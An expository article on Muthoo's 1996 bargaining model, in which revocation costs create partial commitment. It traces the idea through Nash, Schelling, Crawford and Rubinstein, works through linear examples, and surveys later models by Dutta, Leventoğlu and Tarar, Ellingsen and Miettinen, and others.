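# Muthoo's bargaining model of partial commitment with revocation costs

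## Commitment in bargaining before 1996: Nash, Schelling and Crawford

Muthoo's bargaining model is a game in which two people must divide something, and each tries to get more of it by making it hard for herself to give way. Each announces the share she insists on. The commitment is partial because she can still accept less, but she then pays a revocation cost that grows with the size of the concession. Muthoo showed in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (1996) that, under certain assumptions about these costs, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and that a bargainer gets a larger share the more it costs her to concede one further unit. This can seem backwards, because a person who would suffer from backing down looks like the weaker party. The idea is decades older than the model, which is easiest to understand through the problems that earlier writers ran into.

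### Many divisions and no obvious one

Ann and Bob must agree on how to divide a cake of size 1. If they fail to agree, each gets a disagreement payoff of zero. Muthoo (2000), in an introduction for non-specialists, explains that both players would rather agree than not, but each wants as favourable an agreement as possible. Both prefer any division that gives each of them something to no agreement, so their common interest in agreeing rules out almost no divisions.

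For a long time economists thought theory could establish only that sensible bargainers would waste no cake and that neither would accept less than her disagreement payoff. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a survey chapter in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman's *Bargaining*, traces this view from Edgeworth in 1881 to Hicks in 1935. Nobody had a theory of which division the bargainers would choose among those that met both conditions.

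Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, does not help much by itself. It is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by choosing differently while the others keep their choices. In the Nash demand game, Ann and Bob each name a share at the same moment. If the two shares add up to 1 or less, each gets the share they named. If the demands are incompatible, meaning that they add up to more than 1, both get nothing.

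Suppose Ann demands 0.7 and Bob 0.3. If Bob asks for 0.31 he gets nothing, and if he asks for 0.29 he gets 0.29, so he can't improve on 0.3. Likewise, Ann gets nothing if she asks for 0.71 and only 0.69 if she asks for 0.69, so the pair of demands is an equilibrium. The same argument works for 0.5 and 0.5, or for 0.99 and 0.01, so every exact split of the cake is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand the whole cake and get nothing, because neither can get anything when the other demands all of it.

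In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash listed general properties that a reasonable agreement should have, such as wasting nothing and treating identical bargainers identically, and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. This rule, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs, which are what they would get without a deal. If Ann and Bob each value their share of the cake by its size and would get nothing without a deal, the product is x(1 − x), where x is Ann's share, and it is largest at one half. If Ann would get 0.2 without a deal, the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x), and her share rises to 0.6. The division also depends on the bargainers' tastes. If both disagreement payoffs are zero but Bob's satisfaction is the square root of his share, so that his first slice matters far more to him than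 his last, Ann gets two thirds because Bob is more easily satisfied with little.

Nash also wanted to derive this division from a game that people could play. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950), which appeared in a journal in 1953, presents a model of the negotiation process alongside the list of properties. In the model, the size of the cake is slightly uncertain, so demands that add up to slightly more than 1 have some chance of fitting, and the chance falls as the excess grows. If Ann demands 0.7 and Bob demands 0.3, an extra 0.01 is a larger proportional gain for Bob than for Ann, while the added risk of losing everything is the same for both. So Bob raises his demand and Ann lowers hers until each demands about one half. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

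This repair is elegant, but it makes the odd assumption that bargainers can never take back a demand, even when they see that both will walk away with nothing. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had already considered more flexible bargainers in 1930. As Miettinen recounts, Zeuthen's parties may bind themselves to incompatible positions and still back down, and the party with less to lose from a conflict and more to win from standing firm is more willing to insist. Suppose Ann demands 0.8 and Bob 0.6. Ann would lose 0.4 of her 0.8 by giving in, so she should insist only while she puts the risk of conflict below one half. Bob would lose 0.4 of his 0.6, so he can tolerate a risk of up to two thirds. Ann therefore has to concede first. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this reasoning leads to much the same outcome as Nash's. Zeuthen did not ask whether Ann could shift this calculation in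 her favour beforehand by making it more painful for herself to give in.

### Schelling's commitment tactic

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote that each side in pure bargaining is guided by what it expects the other to accept. Whatever the outcome, at least one side would have conceded more if pressed, and the other side knows this. Because logic alone doesn't determine where the two sides settle, Schelling looked to tactics for an explanation. His thesis was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...".

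Schelling's clearest example is a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe him if he says he will pay no more than $16,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would refuse. If the seller would still rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the seller does best to accept that price.

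A forfeit above $4,000 rules out every price over $16,000, while a forfeit of $2,000 is a weaker commitment that leaves the buyer willing to pay up to $18,000. Schelling also saw that the bet commits the buyer only to the extent that it is hard to cancel. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third person would win nothing.

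Real negotiators seldom make such bets, but Schelling thought they often do something similar. Suppose a union means to insist on a wage of $2 and expects management to reply with $1.60. Before the talks, its officials persuade the members that management could afford $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who come back with much less must be incompetent. If the officials then settle low, they might lose control of the members or lose their own posts. Management therefore faces a strike that the union's leaders brought about but can no longer call off. Governments do the same when they rouse public opinion at home before an international conference. Muthoo (2009) opens *Commitment Tactics*, a textbook chapter first printed in 1999, with these two cases and interprets both as partial commitments, which the negotiators can revoke by incurring a cost.

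That reading fits Schelling's text fairly well, although much of his essay concerns commitments that nobody can undo. He remarked that it is hard to establish a commitment, and that neither side knows exactly how strong it is. He also described how people make it easier to back down. A negotiator who wants to give way looks for a reinterpretation of her original demand that lets her claim she has kept to it, and a clever opponent may supply one.

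Both sides can commit themselves, which can prevent a deal. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. When everyone hears every offer immediately, the first person to speak wins. When people bargain by letter, Ann may sign a binding demand while an incompatible one from Bob is already in the post, and there is no sale even though both wanted one. Schelling thought the risk of such a deadlock would deter people from committing. He also noted that both sides would want to undo the deadlock but might still fail, because each way of undoing it leads to a different division and they disagree about which to use.

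The essay became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) and has shaped the subject ever since. It contains almost no mathematics. Schelling argues convincingly that commitment can help a bargainer and that it can end in disaster, but he gives no way to tell which to expect in a given case.

### Crawford's model of impasse

Vincent Crawford was the first to put the argument into a formal game, in an article of 1982 called *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, sets out how it runs:

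1. Ann and Bob decide at the same moment what share to demand. Neither knows yet what it will cost to back down. They know only the odds.
2. If the demands fit within the cake, they divide it and the game ends.
3. If the demands are incompatible, each learns her own revocation cost but not the other's. Each then chooses, again at the same moment, whether to stick or to back down.
4. If only one backs down, she takes what the other's demand leaves over and pays her revocation cost, while the other gets her full demand. If both back down they reach a compromise. If both stick, the result is an impasse and both get zero.

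Crawford fixed the terms of the compromise from outside the game. In Dutta's version, each player who backs down gets what the other offered plus half of what is left, which simplifies the arithmetic and preserves the results about impasse. According to an earlier draft of Dutta's paper, Crawford began with revocation costs that could fall anywhere in a range, found the problem intractable, and switched to costs that were either zero or so high that backing down was never worthwhile.

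Each player has the high cost with probability q, independently of the other. In a draft, Dutta derives an equilibrium in which each demands (1 + q)/2. With q = 0.4, both demand 0.7, and the outcome depends on the costs they turn out to have.

| Revocation costs | Probability | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ann's high, Bob's zero | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ann's zero, Bob's high | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
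| Both high | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Each player expects 0.42 of the cake, and on average 16 per cent of it is wasted. A player whose cost turns out to be zero is indifferent between sticking to her demand and backing down. Sticking wins 0.7 if the other player backs down, which happens with probability 0.6, so she expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Backing down yields 0.3 against an opponent who can't back down and 0.5 against one who can, which also averages 0.42. If Ann had demanded more than 0.7, Bob would stick whatever his cost, and she would expect only 0.18.

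At these odds, it is not an equilibrium for both players to demand half, even though each would then get 0.5. Suppose Bob demands 0.5 and Ann raises her demand to 0.75. Players with zero costs will still back down, so Ann gets nothing with probability 0.16, 0.75 with probability 0.24, Bob's offer of 0.5 with probability 0.24, and a compromise of 0.625 with probability 0.36. Her average is 0.525, slightly more than the 0.5 she would get by demanding half. Bob can reason the same way. Dutta proves that in this version, whenever q is positive but below one half, every equilibrium carries some chance of impasse.

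With q = 0.8, the temptation to ask for more than half disappears. If Bob demands half and Ann asks for more, Bob can't back down with probability 0.8. In that case Ann gets nothing if her own cost is also high and at most 0.5 if it is zero. Even if she took the entire cake in all the remaining cases, she would average no more than 0.28. Half each is therefore an equilibrium, and it is efficient because no cake is wasted. Crawford finds more generally that efficient equilibria typically exist when high revocation costs are likely, and that impasse becomes unavoidable when they are unlikely enough. Schelling's remark that fear of a collision deters commitment therefore holds only when a collision is probable.

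Impasse can be unavoidable but still rare. In the equilibrium where each party demands (1 + q)/2, the probability of impasse is q squared, so at q = 0.1 talks fail 1 per cent of the time. A high q permits agreement but does not guarantee it. At q = 0.8 there is also an equilibrium in which both parties demand 0.9 and reach an impasse 64 per cent of the time. Crawford had left open whether impasse could occur at high q in his own version, and Gori and Villanacci showed in 2011 that it can.

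Crawford could thus explain strikes and failed talks among rational people who would all prefer a deal. He had much less to say about who gets the larger share. His model can't be used to work out how much the wage would rise if the union's leaders made retreat somewhat more painful for themselves, because its revocation costs are either zero or prohibitive.

### Muthoo's first step

Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, also published in 1982, predicts a definite division without commitment. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and a player who refuses a proposal can make a counter-offer after a delay. Both players value cake tomorrow less than cake today. If each values tomorrow's cake at 90 per cent of today's, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, of the cake, and the other player accepts at once. As the delays become shorter, the split approaches one half,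 the Nash bargaining solution for two such players. A refused proposal binds nobody in this game, unlike a demand in the Nash demand game, which binds its maker for good.

Muthoo (1992), in *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining*, unified Nash's and Rubinstein's bargaining games in one model where players can revoke their commitments at a cost. He examined how robust the equilibria of both games are to a small change in how firmly the players are committed, and how the commitments players choose in equilibrium depend on their revocation costs. This moved attention from why bargaining fails, which was Crawford's question, towards what a revocation cost is worth to the player who bears it.

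Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, identifies two limitations of Crawford's game. The players do not know their revocation costs when they make their demands, and the cost does not depend on how much they concede. Neither assumption fits the union example very well. A leader who demanded $2 will probably keep her post if she settles for $1.98, but may lose it if she settles for $1.60. She knows this before she makes her demand, and an experienced manager has a fair idea of it too. Crawford's game leaves open what they would demand if both knew the costs from the start and each further cent conceded added to the cost.

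## Muthoo's 1996 model and its single equilibrium

Muthoo circulated a version of the model as a University of Essex discussion paper in 1993 and published the article in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1996. Each player moves only once. Ann and Bob simultaneously demand shares zA and zB of a cake of size 1. When they make their demands, both know what it would cost either of them to accept less, whereas Crawford's players learn their own costs only afterwards.

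There is also no second stage in which the players choose whether to stand firm. If their demands are incompatible, Muthoo uses the Nash bargaining solution to divide the cake. A player's payoff from a division is her share minus the cost of any retreat from her demand, and the solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two payoffs. If no division leaves both players better off than no deal, they reach an impasse and both get zero.

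This step needs some defence, because the Nash bargaining solution is a formula, not a bargaining procedure. As Dutta notes, Muthoo's 1999 textbook justifies it by its link to Rubinstein's game of alternating offers with very short delays. We can therefore imagine Ann and Bob finding that their demands clash and then haggling quickly, each knowing the other's revocation cost. Dutta points out that this implicitly lets them renegotiate for as long as they like.

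According to Dutta, Muthoo's analysis covers concave utilities and convex costs. Concave utility means that each further slice of cake adds at most as much satisfaction as the one before, and convex costs mean that each further slice conceded adds at least as much to the cost as the one before. Utility and cost must also change smoothly. This rules out Schelling's house buyer, who forfeits his entire $5,000 as soon as he pays a dollar over his limit, but it fits a union leader whose position weakens with every cent she gives up.

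Under some further assumptions about the costs, Muthoo proves that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that a player's equilibrium share rises strictly with her own marginal revocation cost. He also uses the game to select one equilibrium of the Nash demand game, which has infinitely many.

### The linear case

A version with straight lines shows how this works and takes only a little algebra. Suppose Ann and Bob value cake by its size. If the demands fit, each gets her demand plus half of anything left over. If they don't, a player who demanded z and ends up with a smaller share x has a payoff of

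x − k(z − x),

where k is her marginal revocation cost. With k = 1, a player who demanded 0.8 and settles for 0.7 pays 0.1 for her retreat and is left with 0.6.

The payoff above reaches zero when a player's share x falls to kz/(1 + k), which we can call her floor. The floor is half of her demand z when k = 1, three quarters when k = 3, and nine tenths when k = 9. A player with no revocation cost has a floor of zero.

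Floors affect the settlement in the same way as disagreement payoffs. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2002), in *Book Review of “Bargaining Theory with Applications” (Muthoo, 1999)*, give the example of a cake of 100 and disagreement payoffs of 10 and 70, where the parties split the remaining 20 equally and end up with 20 and 80. Similarly, when Ann and Bob both retreat, each gets their floor plus half of the cake that remains above the two floors. Ann's payoff is (1 + kA) times the amount by which her share exceeds her floor, and Bob's has the same form, so the multipliers don't affect which split maximizes the product of their payoffs. If this rule would give Ann more than she demanded, the settlement normally stops at her demand, because a larger share wouldn't reduce her revocation cost any further.

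Now suppose Ann has kA = 1, Bob has kB = 0, and they start from an even split. If Ann raises her demand to 0.6 while Bob still demands 0.5, her floor is 0.3 and his is zero. The rule would give her 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65, but her share is capped at the 0.6 she demanded. She gains 0.1 without incurring a revocation cost, so the even split is not an equilibrium.

Raising her demand helps her only up to 2/3. At that demand her floor is 1/3, and half of what remains is another 1/3, so she gets exactly what she demanded. If she demands 0.8, her floor is 0.4 and her share rises to 0.7. But that is 0.1 short of her demand, and the revocation cost of 0.1 leaves her with 0.6. Bob is also worse off, with 0.3 instead of 1/3.

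The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Take two demands that add up to exactly 1. If the rule would give Ann more than her demand, she can profitably ask for more, and if it would give her less, Bob can. Neither can gain only when the two demands exceed their floors by the same amount. A demand z exceeds its floor by z/(1 + k), so the condition is

zA/(1 + kA) = zB/(1 + kB).

Since the demands sum to 1, Ann's equilibrium demand is

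zA = (1 + kA)/(2 + kA + kB).

No other pair of demands will do when both costs are positive. If the demands add up to less than 1, either player can ask for a little more and get some of it. If they add up to more than 1 and a settlement follows, somebody is paying to retreat and would save money by having asked for less. And if the demands are so high that talks fail, either player could have secured something with a modest demand. (A player with k = 0 can name an inflated figure and drop it for free, so in that special case her demand is not unique, although the division still is.)

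| kA | kB | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The second and third rows agree because the division depends on the ratio of 1 + kA to 1 + kB, which is 2 in both. The same difference in marginal cost therefore gives Ann a smaller advantage when both costs are high. If her cost is 101 and Bob's is 100, she is still one unit ahead but gets only 0.502 of the cake.

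Bob's own revocation cost protects his share. In the third row, he would be left with 1/5 if that cost were zero. The effect of both costs can be seen by working through the best demands step by step. If Bob asks for 0.5, Ann's best demand is 0.6. Bob would then do best to cut his demand to 0.4, so that the two demands add up to 1. Ann would then ask for 0.64, Bob would cut to 0.36, and Ann would ask for 0.656. Her demands get closer and closer to 2/3. In the actual game, they choose only once and simultaneously, so they have to work through these steps in their heads.

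### Power from a cost that nobody pays

In equilibrium the demands are compatible, so nobody backs down or incurs a revocation cost. The costs still matter because they determine what Bob would get if he asked for more. With kA = 1 and kB = 0, Ann demands 2/3. Suppose Bob insists on half. Ann's floor is 1/3, and she gets that plus half of the remaining 2/3, which leaves Bob with the same 1/3 he would have got by demanding only that. If Ann had no revocation cost, insisting on half would have got him half the cake. Schelling's house buyer benefits in the same way from a forfeit he never has to pay.

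The advantage depends heavily on how the two settle a clash. When Ann is below her demand, an extra slice is worth twice its size to her, because she gets the cake and also avoids the cost of having conceded it. To Bob it is worth only its size. The Nash bargaining solution includes the avoided cost in Ann's gain, which shifts the settlement in her favour. If an arbitrator ignored revocation costs and cut the cake in half after every clash, Ann's cost would give her no advantage, and she would do best to demand half. Ann's advantage therefore requires both that Bob know retreat would hurt her and that the process for settling a clash take that cost into account.

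The result that nobody backs down also requires the marginal cost of conceding to be positive from the start, so convexity alone is not enough. Suppose conceding costs Ann four times the square of the amount she concedes, and costs Bob nothing. Ann's cost is convex, but a concession of 0.01 costs her only 0.0004. She now does best to demand about 0.85 and retreat to about 0.71. The retreat costs her about 0.08, which leaves her with about 0.63, more than the half she would get from an even split, and Bob cannot prevent this. Ann therefore revokes her commitment in equilibrium, and the cost of revoking it is wasted.

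Chapter 8 of Muthoo's 1999 book *Bargaining Theory with Applications* is devoted to commitment tactics. His survey *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) illustrates how a high revocation cost strengthens a bargainer, using a territorial dispute between a minority government in a strong democracy and an unelected government. The minority government would suffer badly at home if it gave up land it had promised to keep, while the unelected government would hardly suffer at all, so the minority government can expect the better settlement.

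Two remarks in the survey don't quite match the linear game. The first is that the tactic improves a player's bargaining power only if her cost of backing down is large enough. The formula has no such threshold. If Bob's cost is zero and Ann's is only 0.1, she gets 0.524 of the cake.

The other is a warning that two governments may reach a stalemate if both have made retreat very costly. This never happens in the 1996 equilibrium, but it can happen outside it. Suppose both players demand 0.6. If both have k = 1, their floors are 0.3 each, they settle on half, and each loses 0.1 for having retreated. If both have k = 9, their floors are 0.54 each, which add up to more than the whole cake, so no division is acceptable to both and the talks fail. Ann and Bob avoid this in equilibrium because each knows the other's cost and correctly expects the other's demand. Real governments may well misjudge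 the other's cost or demand, so the survey's warning seems more realistic than the theorem.

### What happens when the costs become very large

As the revocation costs grow without limit, backing down becomes impossible and the game turns into the Nash demand game, which has many equilibria. But as long as the costs are finite, however large, the game has only one equilibrium. Muthoo could therefore choose among the equilibria of Nash's game by finding the one that his model's equilibrium approaches as the costs rise.

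To see how this removes the others, suppose both players have the same marginal cost, k, and Ann demands 0.7 of the cake and Bob 0.3. In Nash's game Bob can't gain by asking for more, because he would get nothing. But if k = 9, he can raise his demand to 0.336 and get it, since Ann would rather give up a little of her share than have no deal. If k = 99, he can still get 0.304. His possible gain shrinks as k rises but disappears only when k is infinite, so this split is not an equilibrium at any finite cost. The equilibrium of Nash's game in which both players demand the whole cake and get nothing also fails at any finite cost. If k = 9, for example, a player who faces a demand for the whole cake can ask for 0.09 and get it.

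As both players' marginal costs of revoking their commitments grow without bound, the ratio of their shares approaches the ratio of those costs. If the two costs are always equal, each player gets half. If Ann's is always twice Bob's, she gets 0.6 when the costs are 2 and 1, 0.656 when they are 20 and 10, and 0.6656 when they are 200 and 100, and her share approaches 2/3.

This account is complete only when both players value cake by its size. Otherwise, the rule of division depends on whether revoking a commitment reduces Ann's satisfaction directly, for instance because she feels humiliated, or takes some of her cake, for instance because she has to pay a fine out of her share.

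If the cost comes off her satisfaction, the limit is the proportional solution, which Ehud Kalai studied in 1977. It gives the players the largest gains over their disagreement payoffs that stand in a fixed ratio to each other. In equilibrium, moving a slice of cake from one player to the other must leave the product of their payoffs unchanged. Write uA and uB for their utilities and u′A and u′B for what a further slice adds to them. The condition is then

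(u′A + kA)/uA = (u′B + kB)/uB.

When the revocation costs are very large, the utility a slice adds directly is negligible compared with the cost it saves. The ratio of uA to uB therefore approaches the ratio of kA to kB.

If the cost comes off the share before the player enjoys it, a further slice is worth 1 + k times as much cake to a player who is below her demand. The condition becomes

(1 + kA)u′A/uA = (1 + kB)u′B/uB.

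This is a weighted, or asymmetric, Nash bargaining solution. It maximizes the product of the two players' gains, each raised to the power of that player's weight, so a player with a larger weight does better. The weights here are 1 + kA and 1 + kB, and their ratio approaches kA/kB, the ratio of the marginal costs, as those costs grow.

The proportional and weighted Nash solutions can divide the cake differently when a player's utility isn't linear in their share. Suppose Ann's utility is her share, Bob's is the square root of his, and their costs grow at the same rate. The proportional solution then makes their utilities equal, which gives Ann 0.618 of the cake. The weighted Nash solution has equal weights in this case and gives her 0.667. If Ann's cost is always twice Bob's, she gets more under the proportional solution (0.828) than under the weighted Nash solution (0.8).

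The limit in Muthoo's model seems to be the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, says that Muthoo's 1996 article supports this solution, whereas his own result is Kalai's. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, also lists Muthoo among the economists who reached the Nash bargaining solution by slightly loosening the commitments in Nash's demand game. Tatur's list is weaker evidence, because it also includes Dutta's 2012 work, in which the limit is the proportional solution. If Dutta's description is right, the cost of retreating in Muthoo's model is most likely taken out of the player's share of the cake. A bargainer like Bob, who is satisfied with little, then loses out for that reason, and also if his revocation cost is lower than the other player's.

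## How later models and experiments tested the result, 2005 to 2026

In Muthoo's game, the bargainers know both revocation costs and commit once, simultaneously. Every commitment takes effect, and the Nash bargaining solution settles any conflict between them. Later researchers changed these rules more or less one at a time. Their work supports the link between revocation costs and bargaining power fairly well, but not the prediction of a single efficient outcome.

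### Haggling after a clash

Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, replaced the Nash bargaining solution with Rubinstein's alternating-offers game. Their negotiators tell the public at home what they will bring back and pay a political cost if they fall short. Public commitment still gives leverage, but when the two sides face similar costs, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by making a high public demand whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made one.

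Linear revocation costs are enough to reproduce the dilemma. Suppose that Ann and Bob each incur a revocation cost equal to the amount they concede (k = 1), that a payoff loses 10 per cent of its value with each round of delay, and that Ann makes the first offer. The table shows their payoffs, net of any revocation cost, when whoever commits chooses the best available demand.

| Who makes a public demand | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
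|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| Ann only | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| Bob only | 0.345 | 0.621 |
| Both | 0.513 | 0.462 |

When both commit, both demand 0.513. Ann gets her demand because she makes the first offer, while Bob settles for 0.487 and incurs a revocation cost of 0.026. Bob knows he won't get what he demands, but a high demand still helps him because it raises what Ann must offer to stop him from refusing and making a counter-offer.

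The waste shrinks as the rounds get closer together. If a payoff one round later is worth 99 per cent as much, Bob's revocation cost is only 0.0025. Dutta notes that Leventoğlu and Tarar get full efficiency only in the limit, where delay doesn't reduce payoffs. Muthoo's efficiency result therefore applies to bargainers who can exchange offers almost instantly. Leventoğlu and Tarar see the dilemma as a reason for slower bargainers to negotiate in secret.

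Political scientists had argued that a leader's public threats can prevent war by showing an uncertain enemy how determined she is. Tarar and Leventoğlu's next model, in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), removes that uncertainty, so public commitments serve only as leverage. When both sides use them, war becomes an equilibrium outcome, although compromise remains possible.

The linear game suggests how this can happen. Let k = 9 for both players, and suppose each would get 0.2 from fighting. If Bob demands the whole cake, he would rather fight than accept less than 0.92. That leaves at most 0.08 for Ann, so she would also rather fight. They will fight whatever she demands, so she loses nothing by demanding the whole cake too. If the disagreement payoffs were zero, as in Muthoo's basic game, it would not be an equilibrium for both players to demand everything.

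### Commitments that may fail

In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a bargaining game in which each player either stays flexible or pays a small fee to try to bind herself irrevocably. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and the fee doesn't depend on how much she later concedes. Both players try to commit to the entire cake.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the core of the argument for the case where commitments always succeed. If two flexible players would split the cake equally, committing to half or less is pointless, because staying flexible brings at least as much and avoids the commitment fee. Ann can therefore expect Bob either to be flexible or to have committed to more than half.

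Committing to 0.8 is worse for Ann than a gamble in which she commits to everything with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays flexible. If Bob is flexible, the gamble gives her 0.9 on average instead of 0.8. If Bob has committed to more than half, a demand for 0.8 always ends in impasse, while the gamble sometimes leaves her free to take what he leaves. The gamble also costs less in fees. The same argument rules out every other demand short of the whole cake.

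If each player's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, both succeed with probability q squared, and talks then break down. At q = 0.9, this happens 81 per cent of the time. Before the fee is deducted, each player expects 0.095 of the cake if both make the attempt, while a player who waits as the other attempts it expects 0.05. Both therefore make the attempt if the fee is below 0.045. At q = 0.99, talks break down 98 per cent of the time if both make the attempt, but they do so only if the fee is below 0.005.

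In Crawford's game, by contrast, a high chance of being bound made an efficient agreement possible. Crawford's players had to name a demand, and demanding half could be sensible. Here a player can wait instead, so nobody bears the cost of committing to half. Miettinen thinks such results challenge the standard view that two bargainers with complete information will reach an efficient deal.

In Tatur's model, two players whose demands clash can each insist or compromise, and if both compromise they settle somewhere between the two demands. When the chance of being bound is very small, they ask for slightly too much but almost always reach a compromise. The player whose commitments are more likely to bind gets the better deal. The split depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, much as it depends on the ratio of marginal revocation costs in Muthoo's limit.

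Tatur's examples count against the claim that nobody backs down. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, publicly ruled out any retreat on pensions and labour issues, but in July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts. The German union IG Metall demanded a wage rise of 5.5 per cent that year, was offered 2.2 per cent, and settled for 3.4 per cent. Opening demands that both sides expect to abandon seem to be common, and Muthoo's equilibrium rules them out unless the first steps of a retreat carry almost no revocation cost.

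The distribution of possible revocation costs also affects whether bargaining breaks down. In the 2011 draft on uncertain commitment, Dutta finds no disagreement in equilibrium if both players face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be higher than if every level were equally likely. The frequent breakdowns in other models result in large part from the assumption that a commitment either binds completely or not at all.

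### Who commits first

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, players choose their demands and decide whether to commit in a single step. Li's *Commitment and compromise in bargaining* (2011) separates the two decisions, so players hear each other's demands before deciding whether to attempt commitment. Efficient compromise then becomes an equilibrium outcome, but incompatible commitments can also occur in equilibrium.

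Chung and Wood (2019), in *Threats and promises in bargaining*, find that when one player commits before the other, the first can use a moderate threat to persuade the second not to threaten at all. Neither player can do this when they commit at the same time.

In a variant of the 2008 game with no fee, a player can do better by making a moderate demand than an extreme one. Let q = 0.6, and suppose that before Bob decides, he sees what Ann is trying to commit to but not whether she has succeeded. If she tries for 2/3, Bob expects 0.4 by waiting, since he gets 1/3 if she is bound and half if she isn't. He also expects 0.4 if he tries for everything, because the risk of impasse offsets his chance of taking the whole cake. Any higher demand from Ann would lead him to make his own threat. By stopping at 2/3 she expects 0.6, compared with 0.32 if both try for everything, and no cake is wasted.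 Chung and Wood add that Ann may sometimes have to combine a moderate threat with a binding promise not to go back on the deal once Bob has given way.

In 2026 Hang and Wen extended the idea to groups in which everyone must agree. In earlier models of such groups, simultaneous commitments delayed agreement. Hang and Wen instead had the players try to commit in a random order, with each seeing which earlier attempts to commit had succeeded. In the only equilibrium where players always behave the same way in the same situation, agreement is immediate and efficient. The first player to commit successfully in effect makes the proposal, and the rest ask for no more than they could expect by waiting. Muthoo's game is efficient even with simultaneous demands, but only because a player who has asked for too much can revoke her demand at a cost.

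### Sticking or accepting

Dutta (2012), in *Bargaining with revoking costs*, stays closest to Muthoo's assumptions. The costs of revoking a demand are known and grow with the size of the concession, and the players choose their demands simultaneously. But Dutta changes how incompatible demands are resolved. As in Crawford's game, each player either sticks to her demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves her, and neither can make a further offer.

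Again the equilibrium demands add up to exactly 1, so nobody pays a revocation cost and no cake is wasted. But there is now a range of equilibria. With linear costs, any split is an equilibrium if the ratio of Bob's share to Ann's lies between

kB/(1 + kA) and (1 + kB)/kA.

Suppose Ann and Bob both have k = 1, and consider a split that gives Ann 0.8 and Bob 0.2. Bob can raise his demand to 0.5. Accepting Ann's offer of 0.2 would then mean conceding 0.3 at a cost of 0.3, which is worse for him than an impasse, so he will certainly hold to his demand. Ann can still keep 0.2 if she accepts 0.5 and bears a cost of 0.3 for her concession, so she gives in and Bob gets half the cake. Bob's commitment is credible because Ann's large demand leaves him so little if he concedes.

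The same tactic fails against a split of 0.6 and 0.4. Bob would have to demand more than 0.8 before he preferred an impasse to Ann's offer, and by then Ann would prefer an impasse too. If he asks for a little more than 0.4, say 0.5, each would rather accept the other's terms than see the talks collapse, but would prefer that the other give way. Who does so depends on what they expect of each other. If both expect Bob to back down because he departed from the agreed split, he has no reason to ask for more.

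| kA | kB | Ann's share under the Nash bargaining solution | Ann's possible shares under stick-or-accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.083 to 0.917 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.474 to 0.526 |

Muthoo's division always lies inside the range. But when revocation costs are low, the range covers almost every possible split, so the precise answer in the third column comes mostly from the rule for settling clashes. As costs rise, the range narrows, and in the limit only the division given by Kalai's proportional solution remains.

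Dutta also proves that a higher revocation cost raises both the lowest and the highest share a player can get in equilibrium. This result is weaker than Muthoo's. When Ann's cost rises from 1 to 3 and Bob's stays at 1, her range moves up from 0.333–0.667 to 0.6–0.8, but the ranges overlap, so her share could fall from 0.65 to 0.6. However, Dutta's result doesn't require Muthoo's assumptions about the curvature of the utility and cost functions.

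### More than one round

Negotiators often resume talks after an impasse. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen let bargaining continue indefinitely. Commitments lapse at random, after which a player can make a new one. If the players' choices depend only on the current situation, the model has a single outcome, as Muthoo's does, but it is an inefficient war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way first.

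Dutta's infinite-horizon model, published in 2024, repeats the stick-or-accept game until a player accepts or the demands are compatible. As in the one-round games, nobody pays a revocation cost in equilibrium, so each round ends in either exactly compatible demands or a standoff. Standoffs can delay agreement, and in some equilibria with delay the players open with extreme demands and soften them over time.

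Dutta then rules out equilibria that both players would want to renegotiate, which he thinks is reasonable for bargainers who know each other well. Under this restriction, the players agree at once. As the marginal costs of concession become very large, only one division remains. It is again proportional, but it now also depends on the players' patience. With linear utility and equally patient players, the range of divisions is the same as in the one-round game. If both have the same very high revocation cost, but Ann loses 5 per cent of a payoff by waiting a round and Bob loses 10 per cent, Ann gets two thirds.

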